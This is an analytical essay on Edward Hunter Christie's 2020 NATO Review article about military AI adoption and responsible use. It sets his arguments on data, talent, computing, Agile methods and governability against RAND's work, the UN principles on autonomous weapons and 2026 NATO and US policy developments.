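# Edward Hunter Christie's 2020 NATO Review article on AI adoption and responsible use

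## The article, its author and NATO's work on AI in 2020

"Artificial Intelligence at NATO: dynamic adoption, responsible use" is an article of about 1,300 words on military artificial intelligence (AI) by the economist Edward Hunter Christie. NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, published it in its online magazine, *NATO Review*, on 24 November 2020. Christie was then deputy head of NATO's Innovation Unit. He discusses how the alliance's member states, or allies, might bring AI into regular use in their armed forces (adoption) and what principles should govern its development and use (responsible use). NATO had no AI strategy until allied defence ministers agreed one eleven months after the article appeared.

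The article opens with definitions and then has two halves. In the first, "Towards dynamic adoption", Christie argues that defence ministries have to invest in specialists, computing and data together. In the second, "Committing to responsible use", he argues that principles for military AI can help engineers build better systems as well as restrain governments. NATO's introductory line fairly describes the article as an account of current efforts to develop AI policy. Christie was involved in this work, which was still unfinished, and he presents no original data.

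Christie does not name an audience, but he seems to be writing for general readers interested in defence and for officials in allied governments. He explains machine learning from the beginning, with a picture and no mathematics, which suits general readers but which an engineer would not need. His practical advice, on matters such as hiring, contracts and data handling, is for officials.

The article is the second in a series by NATO's innovation team on technologies that allies want to adopt. The third, published in February 2021, covers cognitive biotechnology, meaning technology that extends human thinking, sensing and action (NATO, 2021). It reuses almost all of Christie's scheme, including the pairing of "dynamic adoption" with responsible governance. It sorts applications into three classes (recovering lost abilities, raising existing ones, and replacing them with machines) and recommends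 using these classes to help set priorities for investment and for principles of use. The pairing in Christie's title was therefore probably the team's standard way of presenting a new technology, rather than something he devised for AI alone.

### Christie and the white papers

Christie came to AI from economics. According to the Finnish Institute of International Affairs profile *Edward Hunter Christie*, he spent eight years researching trade, investment and energy security at the Vienna Institute for International Economic Studies, then four as chief economist of a European industry association. He joined NATO in 2014 as its defence economist and moved into innovation policy in 2019. An Aspen Institute CE profile, also titled *Edward Hunter Christie*, says his NATO service ended in 2020, so he left within weeks of the article's publication. He later worked at the Finnish institute. His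 more recent posts, listed on the College of Europe's *Edward Hunter Christie* page, include editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Geoeconomics* and adjunct professor of defence economics at Sciences Po in Paris.

In 2020 Christie was lead author of NATO's white papers on AI and on autonomous technologies, which set out the issues for decision-makers. He returned in 2021 as lead consultant on the alliance's AI strategy. The white papers were internal documents, so an outside reader cannot check how closely the article follows them. Sources also differ on the title of the second paper, with Aspen Institute CE using "Autonomous Technologies" and the Finnish Institute of International Affairs using "Autonomous Systems".

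Christie's position meant that he knew what NATO staff were considering, but it also gave him an interest in presenting it well. His article is also easy to mistake for settled policy. Simona Soare (2021), a defence researcher, came close to doing so in *Innovation as Adaptation*, a brief written before ministers had agreed anything. She cites the article for a description of NATO's coming strategies on AI and data, including their five-year goals, but Christie sets no five-year goals in it.

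### A race to adopt

NATO's organised work on new technology was about a year old when the article appeared. In October 2019 allied defence ministers approved a roadmap for what NATO calls emerging and disruptive technologies. *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* (Reding and Eaton, 2020), a forecast from NATO's science organisation, lists the roadmap's seven fields: data, AI, autonomy, space, hypersonics, quantum technologies and biotechnology.

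NATO set up new offices along with the roadmap. Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro write in *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the alliance began this work in 2019 by setting up an Innovation Board, and that it also created a dedicated unit, Christie's, in its Emerging Security Challenges Division. Soare dates both bodies to 2020. The difference may be between when the bodies were founded and when they began work, but neither account settles this. The deputy secretary general co-chaired the board with the Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, who heads the command responsible for modernising NATO's forces.

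The board's job was to coordinate senior leaders and clear obstacles. NATO (2020) reported that on 28 September 2020 the board held its first meeting with a new advisory group of 12 outside experts from universities and industry. The experts urged NATO to treat data as a strategic resource, rethink its dealings with companies outside the defence sector and develop strong ethical principles. Much of what Christie published eight weeks later was therefore already under discussion at headquarters.

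Christie begins with a "global technology adoption race", a phrase he takes from the first article in the series. He writes that rival powers are using new technologies to become richer and militarily stronger at once. He does not name these powers, though Soare identifies them as China and Russia. He offers no evidence for the race and treats it as common ground, which it was inside NATO. In his *Keynote speech* of 25 November, the day after the article came out, NATO's deputy secretary general, Mircea Geoană, also spoke of a race to adopt new technologies "at speed and at a scale".

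The word "adoption" matters here. In a chapter for the book edited by Lucarelli and colleagues, which grew out of a conference held one week before the article appeared, Christie observes that civilian companies and research bodies largely lead in AI, unlike in weapons technology. An army can therefore fall behind just by being slow to adopt existing methods, even if no one in its country has failed to invent anything.

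NATO had limited power to act on that from Brussels. Defence is a sovereign matter, as Lucarelli and colleagues stress, and national governments make most of the decisions. NATO staff can study a question, draft papers, convene allies and propose common standards, but allies adopt joint positions by consensus and buy most of their own equipment. These limits explain much of the article's tone. Christie recommends and suggests, and on shared rules he offers existing national and United Nations principles as a baseline for further consultation.

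### What the article means by AI

Christie uses Reding and Eaton's definition of AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that typically require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions, making predictions or taking action. The AI may be purely digital, or it may be the software behind a physical system such as a drone.

This definition is very broad. Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019), on whom Christie relies for his classes of application, reject definitions built on human intelligence as simple but of no practical use in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the US research organisation RAND. Such a definition does not help a ministry decide which projects count as AI spending or which employees count as AI specialists. The researchers found no agreement on a definition among the people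 they interviewed and built their framework to work without one. The broad definition does no harm in a magazine article, but an official who wanted to measure adoption would need a narrower one.

Most of the rest of Christie's article is about machine learning, which he describes as using statistical algorithms to find patterns in data. He calls it the "second wave" of AI. The first wave, from the 1960s, relied on knowledge that people wrote into the program by hand. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses artificial neural networks, which are models made of several layers of many simple calculating units, where each layer works on the output of the one before.

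His illustration shows deep learning software finding planes, vehicles and buildings in images. To build such a system, people first label these objects in a large collection of pictures. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The trained network can then look for the same kinds of object in new pictures. Christie mentions convolutional neural networks, a common design for this task, which pass small filters across an image. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and later layers to combinations of them, such as the outline of a wing. Training takes large labelled datasets and a lot of computing power, as Tarraf and colleagues explain, while running the trained network takes much less computing power.

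Christie warns that machine learning does badly when trained on small or inaccurate datasets. Under good conditions, he adds, it is faster and more accurate than people on a growing range of narrow tasks, and he gives this as the main reason for its spread. The tasks are narrow in the sense that a network that finds aircraft has learned nothing about supply routes. The article predates the general-purpose language models that now handle many kinds of task.

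Interoperability, a term that recurs in the debate over the article, is the ability of different allies' forces and systems to exchange information and work together. In his chapter, Christie borrows a definition that requires equipment to connect and pass information, and procedures to match well enough for soldiers from different countries to pursue a common goal. For example, if one ally's software marks suspected vehicles in drone footage, a second ally needs to be able to open the file, and its officers need to know how certain a mark has to be before anyone acts on it. AI makes interoperability harder to maintain because allies are adopting it unevenly. Christie judges the United States to be strongly in the lead.

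Testing and evaluation is short for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it suits its intended use. A network could pass verification but fail validation if, for instance, it recognised vehicles at the specified rate in clear summer images but its users needed it for winter. Tarraf and colleagues want such checks during research, development and deployment, and for as long as the system is in service. In 2019 they judged the state of the art "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications would perform well and safely, especially where failure could endanger people. Christie makes the milder claim that further work in the area is essential.

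### Three classes of application

The US Congress had asked for a study of the Defense Department's position in AI, and the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center commissioned RAND to do it. Tarraf and colleagues drew on 102 interviews, 68 of them in the federal government and the rest in industry and universities. They noted that two tasks can look alike to a user but be very different to build. By 2019, for example, it was easy to recognise cats in pictures from the web at a desk in the Pentagon, but it might not have been possible at all to recognise missile launchers in satellite images in real time during a battle.

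They traced such differences to four factors: how far the user controls the environment, how plentiful data, computing power and communications are, how fast the system has to respond, and what happens if it fails. From these they derived three classes of AI. Enterprise AI works in controlled and fairly slow settings where an organisation can recover from mistakes. Operational AI works in settings that are changing, hostile and partly outside anyone's control. Mission-support AI lies between them. Its best-known example is Project Maven, which uses machine learning to help analysts go through drone video. The video is collected in the war zone but processed in the United States.

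*The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a later summary by Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021), sets out how long AI investments made in 2019 would take to produce widespread use.

| Class | Examples from Tarraf and colleagues | Christie's examples | Time to widespread use, from 2019, in Tarraf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | Financial, personnel and health-record systems | Financial and personnel systems | Up to five years |
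| Mission-support AI | Project Maven, logistics planning | Logistics, maintenance, intelligence | Five to ten years for most |
| Operational AI | Patriot air defence, the Aegis naval combat system | Control software for stationary systems or unmanned vehicles | Over ten years for most |

The forecast in the last row is for new investment, not for existing systems such as Patriot and Aegis, which had been in service for decades. The difficulty Tarraf and colleagues had in mind was chiefly that recent machine learning methods are fragile outside the conditions they were built for.

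Christie simplified the scheme by keeping only two of its four factors, control over the environment and the consequences of failure. He left out resources and speed, as well as the timetable. His version is easier to remember, but it omits part of the reason why operational AI is hard. A vehicle at the front may have little computing power on board and no fast link to a distant data centre, which would limit it even if a failure hurt nobody.

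Christie says only that the distinctions "may prove useful" in setting priorities for adoption and for principles of responsible use, because the classes carry different levels of risk. He does not spell out the reasoning, but it can be inferred. Officials could start adoption with something like a personnel system, where data are accessible and mistakes can be corrected, and gain experience there before moving towards the battlefield. Tarraf and colleagues called enterprise AI "low-hanging fruit" for the same reason, but warned that even this would take careful planning and a lot of money. When writing rules, officials could spend the most effort on operational AI, where an error can kill. They could therefore use a single scale of risk to decide where to move quickly and where to demand the most proof, which fits Christie's wider claim that work on adoption and work on responsible use support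 each other.

The scale is only approximate, though. Tarraf and colleagues drew the classes as overlapping circles and called the layout useful but imperfect, since the underlying factors can vary separately. Maven's software, for example, runs in a safe building and only assists an analyst, but if a commander relies on its output to choose a target, a mistake has the consequences of one in operational AI. A ministry would therefore have to classify how a program is used as well as the program itself.

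Christie also measures failure by "immediate danger and potential lethality". By that measure, a personnel system is low-risk even if it unfairly denies thousands of people promotion, and a health-record system is low-risk until a wrong entry reaches a doctor. The three classes are good enough for deciding what to try first but are a weaker guide to which rules a system needs, and Christie does not link specific principles to any of them.

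## Christie's case for faster adoption, and the evidence on it

Christie argues for adoption as an economist. Economists traditionally explain how much a firm or country produces by its labour and capital (the factors of production) and the materials it uses. In Christie's NATO article, the labour behind AI is highly skilled specialists, the capital is computing and storage infrastructure, and the key input is data. A defence ministry can therefore fall behind in AI for ordinary reasons, such as slow hiring, a lack of secure computers or inaccessible records.

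Christie discusses data at more length than talent or computing. In a single sentence on those two, he advises ministries to make their hiring and contracts flexible enough to attract and keep good people, and to deploy secure computing and storage capacity.

### Data and the comparison with oil

Christie asks whether data is the new oil and answers "Essentially no". He grants one similarity, that people have to extract and refine both before use. But burning oil leaves less of it, whereas the supply of data grows as output grows. Oil is also fungible, meaning that one barrel can replace another of the same grade. A dataset is specific to its purpose, so a million pictures of aircraft don't help predict when a gearbox will fail.

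The first difference favours early adopters, although Christie does not say so. An air force that starts using a maintenance tool this year will have a year's more data than one that starts next year. But the extra data helps only if someone records what actually happened to each gearbox. If engineers retrain the tool on its own predictions, they may reproduce its mistakes.

Because of the second difference, a ministry has to record its own activities in digital form and cannot expect a general stock of purchased data to serve every purpose. Christie therefore calls for further digitisation. He says a data policy should cover collection, access, sharing, storage, metadata (information describing the data), documentation, quality control and compliance with the law.

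The gearbox example, which is not Christie's, shows why the list is so long. Sensors have to collect vibration readings, and developers need permission to use them. An ally flying the same helicopter may have readings worth sharing. Each file needs metadata giving the aircraft, date and sensor, and documentation explaining the codes. Someone has to remove readings from broken sensors and check whether most flights took place in one climate, which would bias the result. If the files name individual mechanics, privacy law may apply. A failure at any of these steps can make the rest of the work useless.

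### Why money for computers alone may achieve little

Christie next asks whether the ingredients of AI are substitutes, so that more of one makes up for less of another, or complements, which work only in combination. He concludes that they are far more complements than substitutes and that success takes substantial investment in "all three factors". He had just called data an input, but here he counts it as a factor. The change is harmless and arguably an improvement, because training a model does not use up a dataset the way making a car uses up steel. In that respect, data is more like a machine than a material.

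He offers no measurements for the claim. A small calculation, again not his and with invented numbers, shows how much depends on it. Let T stand for talent, C for computing and D for data, all starting at 1, and let

output = ((T^r + C^r + D^r)/3)^(1/r).

Economists call this a constant-elasticity production function. A lower r makes it harder to replace one ingredient with another.

| Change | Strong complements (r = −4) | Substitutes (r = 0.5) |
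|---|---|---|
| Double computing | +10% | +30% |
| Cut data to a quarter | −67% | −31% |
| Double computing after that cut in data | +0.1% | +36% |
| Double all three | +100% | +100% |

If the inputs are strong complements, even unlimited computing would raise output by only about 11% from the starting point. When data is scarce, extra computing adds almost nothing, while doubling the data from a quarter to a half nearly doubles output. So if Christie is right, a ministry should first find out which input it lacks most. His advice to invest in everything is sound for an organisation weak all round, but one with good computers and unusable records should spend its next euro on the records.

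The true value of r is unknown and probably differs from task to task. Christie concedes that some trade-offs exist. He also mentions simulations as a source of data, and these let a ministry use computing and talent to make up for a shortage of real observations.

### Agile and Waterfall

In his last argument on adoption, Christie recommends that teams use Agile rather than Waterfall methods, based on best practice in the software industry. A Waterfall team writes detailed requirements, then designs, builds and tests, finishing each stage before starting the next. An Agile team starts from a general statement of the problem, gives users an early version and revises it repeatedly.

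He does not explain why AI in particular suits it, but a good reason is that AI requirements are hard to set in advance. A team writing a payroll program can say beforehand what the program must do, but a team training a network to find vehicles in drone footage has to try it to learn how well the training images work and which errors bother analysts most. An accuracy rate that a contract sets three years ahead is therefore a guess.

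Christie's chapter in the 2021 book edited by Lucarelli and colleagues gives more detail on what Agile would require. He names four challenges for adoption: iterative development, skills, access to data and relations with civilian technology firms. He writes that iterative development requires people who build models to have easy access to data specialists and the eventual users, and that contractors among them also need security clearances and entry to the relevant buildings and systems. He found that staff at NATO's Communications and Information Agency and its Innovation Hub already worked in an Agile way, but that the ideas were "unfamiliar or unknown" in many other parts of NATO.

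The chapter is also fairer to Waterfall than the article is. Long cycles give engineers time to test against stable requirements and armed forces time to learn from exercises. Christie says there are no definitive answers on how far Agile should extend to major weapons, or to budgeting, procurement and personnel management.

A year later, in *Defence cooperation in artificial intelligence*, Christie (2022) warned that Agile can harm interoperability, a drawback that the article leaves out and that is separate from any conflict with safety checks. With a large weapons programme, allies have years to buy the same equipment or agree on standards. A small software team may solve a problem in weeks or months, and teams in different countries may solve it in incompatible ways unless they follow very tight standards. If they wait for NATO committees to agree, they lose much of Agile's speed. He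 thought this problem could be overcome, but he also observed that defence institutions had many excellent prototypes and serious trouble extending them across a whole organisation, "let alone" the alliance.

In 2020 Christie counted on NATO's strength in standardisation to keep allied systems compatible, but he did not mention that standards and speed can conflict. The case for Agile is strong for a single country, but for 32 countries it depends on agreeing early on a few things, such as data formats and interfaces, and leaving teams free to change the rest.

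### Skills, civilian firms and money

Christie calls for "high-skill specialist talent" in the article, but the 2021 chapter describes three groups of people. Ministries need many technical experts. They also need to retrain some of their project managers, intelligence analysts, logisticians and lawyers to support and use AI. Senior decision-makers have to learn what AI means for their responsibilities. Teaching materials for the last two groups are cheap. Hiring experts is harder, because defence institutions have rigid rules on pay, tenure and movement between employers.

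Since civilian companies lead in AI, Christie also wants allies to have more ways of working with them. The smallest options are prize competitions, followed by accelerators, which are agencies that find and fund promising ideas. Britain's accelerator gave £36.8 million to 226 proposals in 2018–19, an average of about £163,000 each, which is small compared with the price of most military equipment. Larger sums can come from state-backed venture capital. Christie cites In-Q-Tel, which the US Central Intelligence Agency set up to invest in start-ups that could also serve defence and security agencies. He combines such support with restrictions on exports and foreign investment to keep rivals from buying the same technology.

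His 2022 article shows how far the European Union trailed the United States in private AI investment and defence research spending. In 2020 private investment in AI was about $23.6 billion in the United States and $2 billion in the EU. The EU spent €8 billion on defence research and development that year, against roughly €90 billion in the United States in the 2021 fiscal year, though Christie cautions that the two figures are not fully comparable. The EU produced a larger share of the world's peer-reviewed AI publications in 2019, at 16.4% to America's 14.6%.

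Europe thus had researchers but much less capital, and was well behind in practical adoption. This is consistent with talent and capital being complements but doesn't test the idea, because a region with less investment would also produce less if they were substitutes. The new NATO Innovation Fund could do little to close the gap by itself. Its planned €1 billion over 15 years is about €67 million a year, less than 1% of the EU's 2020 spending on defence research.

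These figures are old, and European defence budgets have grown since. Military Times reports that defence spending by European allies and Canada rose 20% in 2025, when they reached NATO's former target of 2% of national income. Military Times does not give AI's share of the increase.

### Sharing models instead of data

The 2021 chapter discusses how allies with different laws can share data, a problem that the article only lists. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover defence, but some allies have extended all or part of it to their armed forces through national law. Christie calls the result a "complex patchwork". He suggests that governments could commit to common goals for data sharing and each adjust its own law, or that engineers could look for techniques that protect privacy while data are in use.

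Christie's most original suggestion is that allies could exchange trained models and keep the data at home. He credits the idea to Mark Shiffer, an engineer at the American company Redhorse. One ally would train a model on its own data and pass it to the next, which would train it further. Christie argues that this is safe because, if a dataset has several observations, nobody can work out its contents by comparing the model before and after training.

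This is wrong as a general claim. Suppose a toy model stores only the number of measurements it has seen, their average and the average of their squares. An ally adds two measurements. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can calculate that the new measurements add up to 10 and their squares to 58, so the measurements must be 3 and 7. Without the average of the squares, the two numbers would have stayed hidden. Whether data can be recovered therefore depends on how much a model stores relative to what it learned from. Modern neural networks store millions or billions of numbers.

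Recovering data from a real network is much harder than this, and often yields only fragments. But large language models can repeat passages of their training text word for word, and even a fragment may do damage if it gives the location of a radar. Sharing models may still expose less than sharing the files. Allies would have to test each model for leaks before sending it, and treat it as sensitive afterwards. Christie says that the method would need very tightly managed procedures, and that full access to data makes cleaning and documentation easier. His proposal deserves a trial, even though leaks are possible.

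### The case for slower change

In the same 2021 book, Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defense College reported that members of the working group to which Christie's chapter belongs disagreed on whether AI was a revolution or an evolution. Some wanted extensive reform. Others were more cautious, replying that technology is bound up with societies, economies and politics, so rapid reform in the name of efficiency can have unforeseen or even perverse effects. They said the earlier debate on a "revolution in military affairs", the idea that information technology would transform war, had led to questionable policies in several cases.

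Gilli also reports a political objection, that NATO decides by consensus and so will have to move gradually whatever the technology allows. Agile is also difficult because it changes procedures and structures, which affects an organisation's identity and culture. The experts mostly thought that China faces the same trade-off between control and innovation, and that directing its economy from above may stifle some inventions. If so, allies have more time than talk of a race with China implies.

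The report summarises opinions and gives no evidence that slower adopters do better. Its argument is strongest against reforms that are hard to reverse, such as reorganising a command, and much weaker against a six-month trial of maintenance software, which a ministry can abandon cheaply. Christie's chapter is consistent with this distinction, since it advises allies to experiment, learn and revise.

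### Evidence from 2026

General-purpose AI models have weakened one premise of the article, that every use needs its own dataset. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) expects armed forces to use generative AI, which produces new text or images, to draft routine reports, summarise documents, translate technical information and play the enemy in war games. A single model can do all of these tasks, and an officer can give it a new one by describing it. The French Army has already built a language model for staff officers, called Berthier, according to *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026).

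Christie's premise holds better for sensors and weapons, where general models may never have been trained on the relevant signals. An AI assistant for staff work also needs current facts about a force's own units, and its users need realistic examples to test it on. Ministries therefore still need specific data, but they can start using AI for many office tasks with less of it.

Computing remains a problem, at least for NATO's own organisation. Army Technology's *Nato struggle to keep up with allies’ cloud adoption* (2026) describes the alliance as lagging behind some of its members in using cloud computing, meaning computing power and storage delivered over a network. On 25 November 2026 Admiral Pierre Vandier, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Transformation, presented allies with plans for a "combat cloud". It is due to operate in 2027, according to La Lettre's *Les plans de Pierre Vandier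 pour le cloud de combat de l'Otan* (2026).

Some NATO officials now put more weight on rules than on equipment. Major General Paul Lynch, who directs the alliance's intelligence policy, said in May 2026 that an advantage in AI-assisted intelligence comes "primarily through governance, not necessarily through additional capability". In his example, reported in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*, two allies each train a model on their own images, with their own labels and priorities. The models produce contradictory reports, and a commander has no agreed basis for choosing between them, a problem that more computing in either country would not solve.

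Lynch also said that commercial intelligence data mostly enters NATO through "exceptions and workarounds", across 32 national classification systems. He called for common metadata and common documentation of AI models, which closely match items on Christie's 2020 list. Military Times reported that he asked for one common AI model, but Breaking Defense quotes him as saying "common AI model documentation", under which each ally could keep its own model.

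At NATO Edge, a conference held in İzmir, Turkey, in November 2026, Vandier called trust "the most important thing", whether in data sharing, AI agents or decision-making tools (Fatima, 2026, *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare*). He had already told Euronews (2025) that the 32 allies need confidence in the data they use and rules that they understand. At NATO Edge, the alliance and the US Space Force also launched a marketplace to speed up the purchase of commercial space data (NATO, 2026), but allies will still need rules on who may see that data.

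Lynch works in policy and was discussing satellite imagery and maps, so his ranking may not apply to every field. But it shows a gap in Christie's economic argument. Christie mentions sharing as one step in data policy, but his main advice is to invest. In an alliance, the amount of useful data depends on what allies are allowed to combine, so they can increase it by changing the rules as well as by buying sensors.

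Habits also affect adoption. NATO has adopted the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines data from many sources, and all 32 allies have access to it. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, Colonel Arnel David, who runs the system's introduction, says that senior commanders support it and that the resistance comes from a "frozen middle" of officers who would rather stick with PowerPoint. These are largely the people Christie wanted to retrain. But David is promoting the system, and some of the reluctance may reflect reasonable doubts.

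Christie was also right to worry about differences between allies. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence research centre, finds that European NATO countries have adopted AI unevenly and that the United States dominates both military AI and the AI industry. It argues that Europeans must be able to use AI, especially advanced models, in defence without American help. Vandier has said that Europe has no viable alternative to Palantir's battlefield software, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*.

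In the 2020 article, Christie treats computing, talent and data as things that a ministry can acquire with enough money and sensible policies. He does not foresee that a ministry might depend on a foreign government for access to AI. A general-purpose model saves a ministry much of the work of collecting data and training a system, but the ministry then needs continued access to the model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that by July 2026 Washington was deciding which allies could use the AI models most capable in cyber operations. A European ministry could follow all of Christie's advice on adoption and still be refused access to these models.

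## Christie's claim that responsible use helps adoption, and the opposing views

In the second half of his article, Christie writes that there is "a good case" for viewing work on adoption and work on responsible use as "complementary and synergistic", meaning that each should make the other easier. Many people assume the opposite, that rules slow a technology down. Christie argues his case in a few sentences, with the example of governability, the principle that people can detect unintended behaviour in an AI system and disengage or deactivate it.

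### From principle to design and back

Christie observes that some principles imply specific design requirements. Governability, for example, requires technical means of detecting when a system is misbehaving and stopping it, which engineers have to design and test along with the rest of the system. He expects this work to improve understanding of the principle, "leading to more granular and more mature principles" that can guide the next design.

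Christie doesn't work the example through, but an invented case can illustrate it. Suppose an army wants an unmanned truck to carry supplies along a road with 40 metres of clear ground on each side. Governability requires that someone be able to stop the truck, so the engineers class leaving the road as unintended behaviour and add an alarm and a stop command. In tests, the alarm takes two seconds to sound, the operator takes three to react and the radio takes one to deliver the command. At 36 kilometres an hour, the truck covers 60 metres in those six seconds, so it can be well past the clear ground before it starts to brake. The engineers now know that they must halve its speed or make it brake by itself.

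Next they jam the radio, so the stop command never arrives. They could make the truck stop whenever it loses contact, but then an enemy with a jammer could halt a whole convoy. The army has to choose a rule, and might let a truck without contact drive on for one minute to a safe stopping place. An aircraft would need a different rule because it cannot switch off in the air. The original principle did not cover lost contact, and the army had to think about it because of the tests.

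The army would want to know about those 60 metres even if it had no principles of responsible use, and finding out on a test track is cheaper than modifying a hundred trucks later. Christie's claim is most convincing in cases like this, where the user and the public want the same thing, and less convincing when a principle mainly protects people other than the user. For example, checking a personnel system for unfair decisions takes time, and the ministry that pays for the check may see little military benefit. Christie allows for this by saying only that "certain" principles support both good engineering and responsible conduct by states.

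### The American principles of 2020

Christie offers two sources as a baseline for talks among allies. One is the set of principles that some allied governments had already published. He names no government, but his description of governability follows the American wording almost exactly. According to *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Defense adopted five principles after 15 months of consultation, and they apply to both combat and non-combat uses. The table applies them to the imaginary truck.

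| Principle | What the department promised | What it could mean for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use judgement and care and remain responsible for AI | A named officer approves each route |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Engineers check that it detects children as reliably as adults |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and others can audit its methods and data | Investigators can reconstruct why it left the road |
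| Reliable | Explicit, well-defined uses, with testing throughout the system's life | The army approves it for daylight and tests it again before using it at night |
| Governable | Ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate | An alarm and a stop command that work |

American defense officials also expected principles to help adoption. Mark Esper, then defense secretary, announced them with a call to "accelerate the adoption of AI", and his chief information officer said they would guide "testing, fielding and scaling". The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that proposed the five principles, started from the need to keep a competitive advantage in AI. AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020) reported a more practical aim, to persuade American technology companies to work with the military. Christie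 wanted closer ties with civilian firms, but his article does not mention that principles could help adoption in this way. These statements show that officials shared his view nine months before he published it, but they are not evidence that the view is right.

### The 11 UN guiding principles

Christie's other source comes from talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. States hold these talks under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a group open to all the convention's members agreed on ten "possible" principles in 2018. In 2019 the group added one on human-machine interaction and dropped the word "possible". The member states adopted all 11 that November.

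Under several of the principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons, and states must determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. States should also consider how the technology could help uphold the law. Other principles keep humans responsible for decisions on using weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and require the weapons to operate within a responsible chain of command. Under the added principle, interaction between people and machines should ensure lawful use, and the form of that interaction depends on the setting and the weapon.

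Two more deal with practical risks. States should consider the risks of hacking, theft by terrorists and the spread of the weapons, and should make risk assessment part of design, development, testing and deployment. The last three mostly guide the talks. Policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human or hamper its peaceful uses, and they should regard the convention as an appropriate framework.

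The 11 principles are a narrower baseline than the American one, since almost all of them are about weapons and none would help with a personnel system. They also hide disagreements. Most states in the group spoke of "human control", while the United States preferred "human judgement" and insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone term from the group's 2019 report. States also disagreed on whether existing law was clear enough. Allies that accepted all 11 principles could therefore still disagree about what a commander must be able to do.

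### What the article says about law and values

Christie says little about law directly. He lists "lawfulness" with responsibility, reliability and governability among the concepts that allied governments had addressed. In his passage on data, he asks for processes to ensure "compliance with legal requirements". He also cites the UN principles, which affirm humanitarian law, but does not describe their contents. He never uses the phrases "international law" or "allied values". His closest references to values are "responsible state behaviour" and "good governance".

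Lawfulness is also the only concept in Christie's list that is not among the five American principles. The Defense Department treated existing law, naming the Constitution, the law of war and treaties, as the foundation for those principles. Christie lists lawfulness alongside reliability without noting that an army must obey the law of war, whereas it may choose how to interpret its own principles.

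### Why commanders might keep people in charge

In his chapter for the 2021 book by Lucarelli and colleagues, Christie gives a more practical reason for human supervision, which he considers more important than norms. He expects combat to remain so complex and surprising, even at the tactical level, that unmanned systems "might not be able to cope, unsupervised", and commanders will therefore refuse to entrust them with certain tasks. This supports the claim in his article, because an army gains nothing from a system its officers won't use, and tests that show where the system works give them a reason to use it.

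The same chapter describes how rivalry could erode human control. If major powers expect machines to handle most tactical activity, each may fear that another will soon make decisions faster. Christie predicts "a partial crowding out of human constraints" as each tries not to fall behind. He thinks governments already reason this way, since states with less potential to build such weapons tend to ask for international limits and leading powers to resist them.

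Together, the two arguments imply, though Christie does not say so, that commanders' caution protects human control only while machines are visibly unreliable. As machines improve, there is less practical reason to supervise them and more pressure to stop. An army would then need a firm principle of human control more than before, and would find it harder to keep.

### The argument for speed

By 2026 the American government was describing some of the checks that Christie calls essential as obstacles. The change began in 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order making AI "dominance" national policy. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, in which he writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

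Hegseth argues mainly that armed forces learn what a tool is good for by using it, so a force that gathers feedback in days will improve faster than one that takes years. Commercial AI also changes so quickly that a force that spends a year approving a model ends up with an old one, so he wants the newest models in use within 30 days of public release. He lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

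A rough calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose testing delays a tool by two months but would catch a fault that would otherwise take the tool out of service for a year. Counting only months of use, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above one in six. If a better model will replace the tool after six months, the fault can take away at most six months of use, and the chance must be above one in three. Rapid progress in AI therefore strengthens the case for speed, at least for tools whose faults hurt nobody. For the truck, the calculation would also have to include the risk of hitting people.

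The strategy also gives "Responsible AI" a new meaning. Hegseth rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses, and he orders that contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. His list of blockers does not include responsible AI, although Defense One (2026) counted it among them. He does not name or repeal the five principles of 2020, but he orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy.

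Trump was more balanced five months later. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, he blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", but he also requires "rigorous" testing and evaluation and orders standard test methods within 120 days. He requires controllability too, which he defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This is close to governability, though the definition does not mention switching a system off. He also addresses who can disable a system, which Christie's example does not. Contracts must ensure that no company can disable a system on which American forces depend.

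Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it "pays lip service" to rights and legal limits. Both describe the memorandum's emphasis fairly, but an engineer who followed its section on assurance would do much of what Christie recommends.

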